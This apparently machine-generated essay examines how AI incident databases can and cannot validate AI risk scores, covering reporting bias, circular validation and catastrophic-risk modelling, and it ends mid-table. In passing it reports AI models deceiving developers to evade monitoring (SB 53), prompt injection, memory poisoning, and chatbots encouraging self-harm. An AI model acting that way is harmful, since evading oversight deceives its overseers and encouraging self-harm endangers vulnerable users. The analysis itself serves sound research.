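# AI incident reports as evidence for validating AI risk scores

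## Risk scores, incident databases and what validation means

A risk score is a number, rank or tier meant to show how likely an AI system, a use of AI or a hazard is to cause harm, and how severe that harm would be. Companies use these scores to decide which systems need a closer review before launch, and lawmakers use them to decide which uses need rules. Several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents. Each entry, called an incident record, describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match or a court filing with citations that a chatbot invented.

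Assessors usually score a system before it has been in use for long, so most scores are forecasts. Incident records come later and seem a natural way to check them. We might trust a score more if systems with high ratings later appear in incident databases with serious harms. How much this check can prove depends on what exactly the score means and how the incidents came to be recorded.

### Types of risk score

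The most familiar type is the likelihood-times-severity grid. An assessor rates a harm's likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings. The grid is based on a standard definition of risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses the same definition in *Article 3* (European Commission). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), describes risk in much the same way.

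Multiplying likelihood by severity loses information. A harm with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, and so does a harm with likelihood 5 and severity 2, although the first may be a rare death and the second a weekly nuisance. The ratings are also only ranks, so a severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2, and the product gives a rough ordering at best.

Security specialists use a different kind of score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, and how much a successful attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS, states that the base score measures severity, not risk, so a flaw can score 9.8 even if no one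 ever attacks it. The security non-profit OWASP has developed an AI counterpart, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines the CVSS score of the underlying flaw with ratings of ten features of AI agents, such as how far the agent acts on its own and which outside tools it can control.

The AI Act sorts AI into four tiers. It prohibits a few practices whose risk legislators judged unacceptable. High-risk uses, including some in hiring, education and policing, carry heavy obligations. Some other systems have only transparency duties; chatbots, for example, must disclose that they are machines. Everything else falls in the minimal-risk tier and has hardly any duties. A system's tier depends mainly on what it is for, so two hiring tools can share a tier even if one makes ten times as many mistakes.

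### How the databases collect and publish

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, began as a collection of press stories. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, started with links that Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson had gathered, took search terms from those links, and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of Google results. No law required anyone to report AI failures, so the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* cautions that the collection represents only "public incidents".

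Today anyone can submit a source, and editors decide what to do with it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing, while an incident ID is the editors' own summary of one event, so ten articles about one crash count as ten reports and one incident. A new incident has to pass five tests: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A single source can be enough evidence. The editor then writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and tags the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors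 do not rule on whether the allegations are true, which is why "reportedly" appears so often in the titles.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held about 1,600 incidents in November 2026, and people add new ones by hand. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new incident IDs between February and April 2026, some of them for older events. Atherton, the lead editor, has done much of this work. The leaderboard on the database's *About* page lists 902 new incidents under Atherton's name and 156 under anonymous submitters, who rank second.

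The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has hardly any human editing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could. The pipeline then classifies each article separately and gives the event the majority label, so an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model uses three of the articles to write the title and summary and fill in fields such as harm type and severity. The OECD does not verify the underlying stories.

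This method produces far more entries. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. That total is not comparable with the AIID's 1,600, because many hazards are warnings or plans. Entries dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that asset prices will collapse, and an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of a data centre in orbit. The OECD's methodology is also inconsistent about the number of new entries a day, giving about 10 in one passage and 30 in another.

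The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers a broader subject. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It has since become a public resource that also covers algorithms and automation in general. Members of the public can propose entries through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and staff review them against a user guide. The staff are especially interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies to which a lack of transparency contributed. The repository publishes its entries on its website and as a spreadsheet that users can filter by location, industry, technology and other fields. An undated self-description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives its size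 as "1,000+", which is a minimum.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and adds labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes a pipeline, run by the company Arcola AI, in which a language model reads the reports on each incident and classifies it by type of risk, cause, harm and AI Act tier. To assess severity, the model rates each of 13 kinds of harm from negligible to catastrophic, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. Because the scale applies to single incidents, it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. The team has spot-checked the labels and compared them with human experts' in a pilot on ten incidents, but a full validation study is still to come. The tracker is attractive for testing risk scores because it turns free text into numbers, but a language model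 produces those numbers from press reports that an editor selected.

### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions behind these collections with those in recent laws. It finds that some definitions require harm to have occurred, while others also include events that could have caused harm but did not. The table adds California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

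| Source of definition | Term | What has to have happened | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | AI incident | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment in which AI played a part | Yes, if something outside the system averted the harm |
| OECD (used in AIM) | AI incident | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | No; the OECD classes them as AI hazards, which AIM also lists |
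| AIAAIC | AI incident | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Yes, potential harm is enough |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment | No |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Death or injury through tampering with a model's weights or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by the model | Only for deception |

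Even sources that count near misses define them differently. Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and an interruption from outside the system. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because the interruption comes from a built-in safeguard. Perset and Aranda have no such test. They class near misses as hazards, together with AI-related risks in general, so a narrowly avoided crash and an economist's warning about AI can both be hazards.

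The legal definitions are also narrower in other ways. *Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), note a separate duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. SB 53 concerns only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in property damage. The clause on deception is the exception in the table because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way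 that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### One false alarm under each definition

On 20 October 2025 an AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty Doritos bag as a firearm. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student, although school safety staff had quickly established there was no weapon, according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025).

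The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists this event as *Incident 1250*, with three reports attached. The editors name Omnilert as the alleged developer and the county's public schools as the deployer. The event is classified under MIT's scheme as unintentional and as a lack of capability or robustness, with the labels marked as machine-made. The OECD's AIM entry, *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), collects more than thirty articles and classes the event as an incident with psychological harm and harm to rights. One of those articles has a headline blaming human error rather than the detector. The model still labelled it an incident, with the explanation that the false detection had played a "pivotal role". The event also meets AIAAIC's definition of an incident because it became public and caused harm.

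Even if the school had been in Europe, it is less clear that the AI Act would have required a report. Nobody died or was seriously injured, so the event would have to qualify as a breach of fundamental-rights law. The detector would also have to be a high-risk system, and a camera that recognises objects rather than people does not obviously match any of the uses on the Act's list. SB 53 would not apply, because the detector is not a frontier model and the event involved none of the harms in the statute.

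Milder versions of the same error show the differences more clearly. At Parkville High School, in the same county, staff moved students to a supervised area while police searched and found no gun. The AIID recorded this separately as *Incident 1267*. In Florida a detector mistook a clarinet for a gun and set off a lockdown, which the OECD's AIM logged as *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025). Now suppose that the detector at Kenwood had made the same mistake, but a member of staff had cancelled the alert before anyone called the police. Under the OECD's terms the event would still be a hazard, provided that a newspaper reported it. Under the AIID's rules it would probably not qualify for a record, because human review of alerts is part of how the system is supposed to work.

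So a risk score for gun detectors could look well founded when tested against one database but not another, even if the detectors stayed the same. Anyone who tests a score first has to establish which events it was meant to predict.

### Ground truth, validity and reliability

To test a score or a classifier, researchers compare it with data that they treat as correct, called the ground truth. Despite the name, these data can be wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which the ground truth consisted of labels that two human reviewers agreed on after discussing ten incidents. The reviewers had often disagreed before the discussion.

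Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Criterion validity matters most for incident records. It is how well a score agrees with an independent measure of the same thing, taken now or later. For a likelihood-times-severity grid, that means comparing the score with how often harm follows and how bad it is. A CVSS score should be compared with the damage done if somebody exploits the flaw, not with the number of attacks. Whether a system belongs in its AI Act tier is a legal question, and answering it doesn't establish whether systems in higher tiers do more serious harm, which is a statistical question.

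A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when the same person repeats it, or when different people apply it to the same case. Reliability alone guarantees little, as an invented example shows. Two reviewers score four gun detectors for risk, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), and someone then counts the false alerts that end in a police search.

| Detector | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Searches after false alerts, per 100 schools in the next year |
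|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two reviewers agree on every detector's score, and would agree again next month, but their ranking is the exact reverse of the correct one. Both followed a rule that gives a low score to products with few past complaints. The newest product makes the most errors, but it has had the least time to attract complaints, so it gets a low score. Adding a third reviewer who follows the same rule would make the scores seem more reliable without correcting them.

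In the MIT pilot, a less extreme case from practice, the team ran each of eight language models three times on the same incidents and measured the consistency of each model's answers separately from their agreement with human labels. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across five classification schemes. But with the original instructions it fell clearly short of the human baseline in assigning AI Act tiers, and it caught up only after the team rewrote the instructions. Ten incidents are too few for firm conclusions about any model, but they are enough to show that consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with human labels.

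Poor reliability, on the other hand, does limit validity. If two reviewers give the same detector a 1 and a 4, at least one of them is wrong about it. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect on correlations in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a risk score has a reliability of 0.8 and the incident severity ratings used as the criterion have a reliability of 0.5. Even if true risk and true severity were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only about 0.63. Noise in the incident records would cause part of that shortfall, so a researcher who attributed all of it to the risk score would be mistaken.

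The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which can easily be false for incident data. If one language model reads a press report and assigns both the AI Act tier and the severity of the harm, a lurid article can raise both labels. The correlation is then too high, and the tier seems to predict severity because both labels reflect the article's tone.

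## The argument for testing risk scores against incidents

The argument for checking risk scores against incident records assumes that a good score ranks systems or harms by expected harm (likelihood and severity combined). It also assumes that incident records track harm, so that more damage from AI leads to more records or to records of worse events. If both assumptions are true, a good score should agree with the records, and agreement gives us some reason to trust the score.

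The premise about scores fails for scores that measure something else, such as CVSS base scores and AI Act tiers. The premise about records is harder to assess because the number of records depends on more than the amount of harm.

### What a count of records depends on

A harm can enter a database only if people use the system, the use goes wrong and someone reports it. For any system or type of harm over a given period:

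expected records = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people or decisions, through which a harm could occur. Harm per unit is the number of harmful events per use, person or decision. The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event is recorded as an incident. The formula holds by definition if each harmful event produces at most one record, though actual counts will vary by chance around the expected number.

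Two invented systems show how badly counts can mislead.

| | Chatbot | Clinic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1 billion | 2 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 1 | 50 |
| Harmful events per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 2% |
| Expected records per year | 10 | 2 |

The clinic tool is fifty times as dangerous per use, but the chatbot has five times as many records. A score that correctly ranked the clinic tool as riskier would fail a test against these counts. If hospitals then had to report errors and the tool's reporting probability rose to 20%, its expected number of records would rise to 20. The same score would then pass, although neither system had changed.

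A score of harm per unit can therefore be tested on counts only if exposure and reporting probability are known, in which case we can divide by them, or equal across the systems, in which case they cancel out. For a long list of systems, logarithms turn the product into a sum. The covariance of the score with the counts (the extent to which they rise and fall together) then splits into three parts:

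cov(score, log expected records) = cov(score, log exposure) + cov(score, log harm per unit) + cov(score, log reporting probability)

Only the middle term is evidence that the score is right. If exposure and reporting vary but are unrelated to the score, the other two terms are zero and a large sample can still give a fair answer. This is a strong assumption, because assessors may well give higher scores to famous, widely used systems, which journalists also write about more.

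Some scores are meant to include exposure. A legislator deciding which uses of AI need rules may care about total harm, and by that standard the chatbot in the table is the bigger problem. A score like this needs no correction for exposure, but differences in reporting can still distort the test.

The formula also counts a death and a nuisance as one event each. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 with a series that weights each incident by severity. The two series correlate at only 0.47, and months with many incidents did not always have severe ones, so a score could match one series but not the other.

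*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A lower bound can show that a problem is at least a certain size, but it doesn't help rank harms by how common they are. If one harm has at least 10 incidents and another has at least 2, either could be the more common.

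### Four kinds of test

A coverage test checks whether a risk-scoring scheme includes every kind of harm that has occurred. It needs only one credible record of each kind, so unequal exposure and reporting affect it less than they affect other tests. But it doesn't check whether the scores are right, and a scheme can pass by listing every conceivable harm.

Researchers can also compare a score with existing ratings, such as an expert ranking or severity labels on past incidents. If the two agree, they may both reflect the real risk, or they may share an error.

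A prediction test fixes the score before counting later incidents, so those incidents cannot influence it. Exposure is still a problem, because a list of systems ranked by number of users would probably predict next year's incident counts fairly well, even though it contains no information about how dangerous each use is. According to Sidhu and colleagues, other safety-critical fields have established methods for forecasting incidents, while work on AI incidents has concentrated on general patterns and causes.

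Calibration applies to scores that are probabilities. If an assessor gives many systems a 10% chance of a serious incident within a year, about one in ten should have one. Suppose the forecasts for three groups of systems are 1%, 2% and 4%, and the true rates are 10%, 20% and 40%. The groups are ranked correctly, but every forecast is ten times too low. Most AI risk scores cannot be tested for calibration, because "4 out of 5" and "high-risk" are not probabilities.

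Calibration is also the hardest property to test with incident records, because the test requires knowing the probability that a harm is reported. Testing a ranking requires only that this probability be the same for every system. If only one harm in a hundred ends up in a database, accurate forecasts of rare harms will look about a hundred times too high.

### Corporate warnings and the incidents that followed

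Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must disclose their material risks to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies had warned of the kinds of AI harm they were later involved in. They gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. They sorted incidents and warnings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines published lists of AI risks.

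In half of the 1,901 cases, the company had not named the type of risk before the incident and did not name it in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%.

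The incident records were largely independent of the filings, since companies wrote the filings and outsiders compiled the records. The same language model labelled both, which could have introduced shared errors, but its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages, where 1 is perfect agreement.

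Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain the pattern. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year 1,000 times. Across the shuffles, companies would have named an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. The number of risks each company lists therefore does not explain why social harms are nearly absent from the filings.

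Still, this test measures only coverage. The filings list risks without ranking them or giving probabilities, and a company that mentioned all 24 types in vague terms would get a full score. Almost half of the valid matches were based on a general sentence about all of the company's AI. Securities law also requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a filing that leaves out harm to Turkish newspapers may still comply with the law.

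### An expert ranking and an incident ranking

OWASP publishes a list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of that project, compared an expert ranking of risks with a ranking based on incident data. About 29 practitioners produced the expert ranking by scoring 20 candidate risks for importance. For the incident-based ranking, three language models sorted 6,639 records into the same categories, and a statistical model corrected the counts for the language models' estimated classification errors.

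The two rankings hardly agreed across the 17 of 20 categories that had enough data to compare. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate.

The individual mismatches are more informative than the average:

| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank | Lambros and Wilson's explanation |
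|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile text that a model treats as an instruction) | 1 | 12 | Developers defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and become public |
| Persistent memory poisoning (corrupting what an AI agent stores between sessions) | 4 | 16 | The threat is new |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | AIAAIC holds many deepfake cases, and the category overlaps with others |

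In the formula, good defences lower the harm per unit, a new threat has had little exposure, and a database that collects deepfakes raises the chance that a deepfake is recorded. Each explanation is plausible, but incident counts alone cannot confirm any of them. Prompt injection could also rank low because victims don't notice it, or because nobody files it as a software flaw.

The corpus is a further difficulty because about 95% of its records come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. The comparison is therefore mostly between experts' fears and the flaws that security researchers find and report, neither of which directly measures harm.

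Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust. They had four other classifier models relabel a test set, and none was more accurate than the original method. This result is evidence about the labelling of incidents, but it cannot show that the experts were right, because the test did not use their votes.

The votes and the incident records were at least separate sources, although the experts had presumably read about some of the incidents. Future tests will be less independent, because the 2026 list gives the votes three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. Anyone who tests the list against the same corpus will find some agreement because the scores already include that data.

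### Scores tested on their own ingredients

Validation is circular when the criterion a score is tested against contains the score, or when both come from the same source. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues trained a neural network to score the severity of security threats to machine-learning software. They compared its scores with the CVSS ratings of 651 vulnerabilities and with cost annotations for 87 incidents in the AIID. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.63 for the CVSS ratings and 0.58 for the costs.

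The paper describes both criteria as external, but the CVSS ratings are not. The network is trained to predict a composite of three CVSS figures: 50% base score, 30% exploitability score and 20% impact score. It also receives CVSS data as input features for each vulnerability. The correlation of 0.63 therefore measures how closely the network's output follows ratings used in its training, and is little evidence that the output reflects real risk.

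The costs could be better evidence, because money lost in an incident is closer to actual harm. But where Foundjem and colleagues report the result, they refer only to "incident-cost annotations", without explaining who made them, what counted as a cost or how they chose the 87 incidents. AIID editors do not routinely record costs, so presumably someone added them later. If that person used the same threat descriptions as the network, or knew its scores, this comparison would be circular too.

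It is also unclear how each incident got a severity score, because the network's graph contains vulnerabilities, software components, GitHub issues and attack techniques, but no incidents. One reported figure also looks wrong. The study defines top-ten precision as the number of cases that appear in both top tens, divided by ten, so a single run could not produce the 0.78 it reports for the costs, though an average over several runs could. Even if the costs are sound, with a sample of 87 the true correlation could be anywhere between roughly 0.4 and 0.7.

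In a separate trial, 16 security analysts responded to alerts 24% faster when the alerts were sorted into queues by score. This suggests that the scores are useful for organising work, but it doesn't establish that the alerts in the top queue were the most dangerous.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, set out to rank types of harm using AIAAIC incidents. Experts had produced 816 annotations showing the type of harm and the group affected. The researchers put nine groups in order of severity, from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5) and vulnerable groups (7) to the general public (9). A type of harm gets a high score if it falls mostly on groups near the top. They define the score, AIH, as the area under a curve, but with nine groups it simplifies to:

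AIH = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, equivalent to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harms scored 0.73, and financial and business harms 0.51. The formula does not account for the severity of harm, so an artist's death contributes a rank of 1 and a minor annoyance to the general public contributes a 9.

Vei and colleagues say that their ordering of the groups is only an illustration and that users can choose their own. But by their calculation, the score for physical harms could be anything from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on that order.

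To validate AIH, they compare it with the Criticality Index (CI), a measure from cyber-risk research, and treat a strong correlation as confirmation. But they also prove that one is a linear function of the other. For nine groups:

AIH = (8/9) × CI + 1/18

Apart from rounding, the correlation is therefore perfect for any data, including random numbers. Their other checks test stability. The ranking of harms barely changed when they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the top and bottom places stayed the same when they deleted 80% of the annotations. These results are signs of reliability, but a score can be very reliable and still ignore how serious injuries are.

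Other schemes build incident counts into the score. *CORTEX* (2025), a framework for scoring AI systems in operation, estimates a vulnerability's likelihood from how often related incidents appear in the AIID. Vulnerabilities in the most frequent quarter get a likelihood of 5 out of 5. This treats a count as a likelihood without adjusting for exposure or reporting, and it means the AIID can no longer serve as an independent test of the score. *CORTEX* also uses labels from the MIT AI Incident Tracker and signals from the OECD's monitor, with the aim of reducing bias from any one dataset, but the tracker is built on the AIID and cannot correct for what the AIID leaves out.

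### A holdout in time without a harm outcome

Researchers can guard against one form of circularity by building a model on data up to a certain date and testing it on later data, a method called a temporal holdout. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) used this method in *RiskLens* to evaluate a tool that shows product teams past incidents relevant to a new AI product.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance, and trained a smaller ranking model to reproduce those ratings. GPT-4o then compared the tool's recommendations with those of a simpler method based on similar wording, with their sources hidden. It chose the tool's in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. For the holdout test, the researchers applied the model they had trained on data from May 2023 to October 2024 to 150 products from the following twenty months. It won 128 of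 the 150 comparisons, or 85.3%.

The products in the test were new to the model, but GPT-4o had labelled the training data and also judged the test, so its preferences affect both. As a check, one researcher judged 50 pairs and a second verified the judgments, which agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of cases (kappa 0.71). This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect a quirk of GPT-4o, although both researchers had helped build the tool.

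More importantly, the holdout test measured relevance. It showed that the tool can still find apt comparisons for later products, which is what its makers wanted to know, but not whether those products went on to cause the harms in question. RiskLens also displays ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which are the closest it comes to a risk score. The 21 participants in a user study rated them as fairly useful, but the study did not compare the ratings with later events. The team might have had enough data for a first attempt at that comparison, since it added 1,688 newly documented incidents from the holdout period.

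### What incidents can refute

Incident records are more useful for refuting claims than for confirming scores. One well-documented case is enough to show that a scheme was wrong to treat a harm as impossible or leave it out. Low exposure and poor reporting make records rarer, but they do not make a genuine record false. AIID editors do not rule on allegations, so anyone relying on a record has to check its sources to confirm that the case is genuine.

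Incidents are useful when designing a scheme because experts who work from imagination or from last year's list can miss failures that are already happening. Lambros and Wilson mention both recent reading and the previous ranking as likely influences on their voters. A scheme for gun detectors might concentrate on missed weapons, but the Kenwood case shows that it should also cover false alarms, such as the one that led to the armed search of a student with a bag of crisps.

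A lack of incident records is much weaker evidence for lowering a risk score than recorded incidents are for raising one. It may mean that a harm is rare, that few people use the system yet or that nobody reports such harms. Persistent memory poisoning ranked 16th in the OWASP incident data, but it would be rash to lower its score for that reason.

### Harms with no record

Risk scores are hardest to test for the gravest harms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts about models of catastrophic risk, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over an AI system. An insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods, but the catastrophes in these risk models have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. We cannot show that such a model is accurate without observing the outcomes it is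 meant to help prevent.

A record with no catastrophes is weak evidence about how likely one is. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90%. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the probability is about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore hardly help us choose between these two estimates, though they differ by a factor of ten. By the usual 95% standard, those ten years rule out only annual risks above about 26%. These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, and AI systems have changed far too much in ten years for that assumption to hold.

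Smaller incidents do not easily fill the gap. Records are relatively good in cybersecurity, but Jackson and colleagues note that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that vulnerability databases usually do not record whether AI played a part. A score that works well for frequent, minor harms, such as chatbot errors, may also be useless for rare, extreme ones, such as those from biological weapons, because they can have different causes.

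The workshop's participants proposed partial substitutes. One is to vary a risk model's inputs and see which ones change the result. This shows where an error would matter most, but not whether there is one. Another is to test single steps of the risk model. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers measure how much better novices do at a hacking task with access to an AI model, and they can compare the result with the figure the risk model uses for that step.

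This is real evidence, and nobody has to wait for a disaster to get it. But it validates only the steps that someone has tested, and errors in the others multiply. If a scenario has five steps and each estimate is double the true value, the final probability is 32 times too high. Errors in the same direction are quite likely because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at the others, yet most current risk models treat the stages as independent.

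## Which harms get recorded and which do not

Incident records are missing not only for catastrophes but also for many smaller harms that have already happened. When a faulty model rejects a loan application, the applicant usually learns only that the bank turned them down. The probability that a harm gets reported is hard to observe because a database contains only the harms that were reported.

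### Six filters between a harm and a record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. It gives no pass rates, so those in the table below are invented. The table compares a shocking answer from a popular American chatbot with a loan refused by a biased credit model in a country that gets little press coverage.

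| Filter | What has to happen | Chatbot answer | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 90% | 10% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | Evidence of it exists and survives | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The evidence reaches someone who reports it | 80% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 80% | 20% |
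| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 80% |
| All six | | 49% | 0.024% |

Each percentage applies only to the harms that passed the filters above it, so multiplying the percentages gives the overall probability of reporting. The chatbot answer is about 2,000 times as likely as the other case to be in the database, although the two differ by at most a factor of nine at any one filter.

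The chatbot's user sees the bad answer and can post a screenshot, which gets the harm past several filters. To detect bias in the credit model, somebody has to compare thousands of decisions and notice that applicants from certain postcodes do worse. Even then, people may blame the branch staff instead of the model. The bank has little reason to publish its data, and it may replace the model before anyone asks. A law requiring the bank to disclose everything it knew would raise the disclosure rate from 10% to 100%, but the overall probability that the harm gets recorded would still be only 0.24%.

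The table counts every refused loan as a separate harm. But if a journalist exposed the model, editors would probably record the whole pattern as one incident, so 10,000 refusals might produce a single record.

The same paper offers a rough comparison with real data. It estimates that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations with US users seeking support over them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) using a language model found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of those 12 concerned individual people; the others were safety tests or stories about a general pattern.

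The estimates extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That error would be small compared with the gap between millions of conversations and a dozen records. Most of the conversations presumably did not end in physical injury, and according to the paper, cases without physical injury seldom reach a database. The records are therefore poor evidence of how chatbots usually respond to people in distress.

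### What makes a harm newsworthy

Because the main databases rely on the press, journalists' choices affect most of the filters. In 1965 the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, and tested some of them on Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Under their list, an event is more likely to be reported if it is surprising or negative, involves powerful countries or famous people, or can be told as a story about an individual. They also included timing, because an event that unfolds within a day suits a daily newspaper better than one that takes years. By this factor, a car crash is more likely to be reported than a credit model that slowly reduces lending to one district.

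AI researchers describe a similar pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* expects records to favour sudden, dramatic and novel harms that are obviously caused by AI, especially when the victims are vocal, well resourced and English-speaking. It expects few records of slow or diffuse harms to marginalised groups, and places bias cases that reach a court in between. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cautions that the media prefer surprising or controversial events and may represent some groups of victims better than others. Both papers offer judgements about the direction of the reporting bias, but neither measures how much each trait adds to a harm's chance of being in a database.

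Journalists are more likely to cover the first scam that uses a cloned voice than the thousandth. If they lose interest as a harm becomes common, each incident becomes less likely to be reported, and the number of recorded incidents can level off while the number of victims keeps rising.

Press attention is also very uneven among the incidents that get covered. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports, mostly in English and Chinese, into 54,386 AI incidents. The average incident had about five reports and the largest had 151, but 29.8% had only one. Some of those single reports belong with other incidents, because the software tends to split events. In a test, it turned 351 known incidents into 476 groups. Even so, a large share of incidents seem to be on record because of one article, and it is reasonable to suspect that many others narrowly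 missed being reported.

### Skews by country, language and company

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, analysed the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID as they stood on 5 May 2024. Richards and colleagues used a copy of the AIID from 10 March 2025 to count how often the developer or deployer was on a list of 16 "Big Tech" names, such as Google, Tesla and TikTok.

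| Database | Incidents | What the researchers counted | Largest or notable shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | 905 | Country | US 46.9%, UK 6.5%, China 5.9%, India 2.3% |
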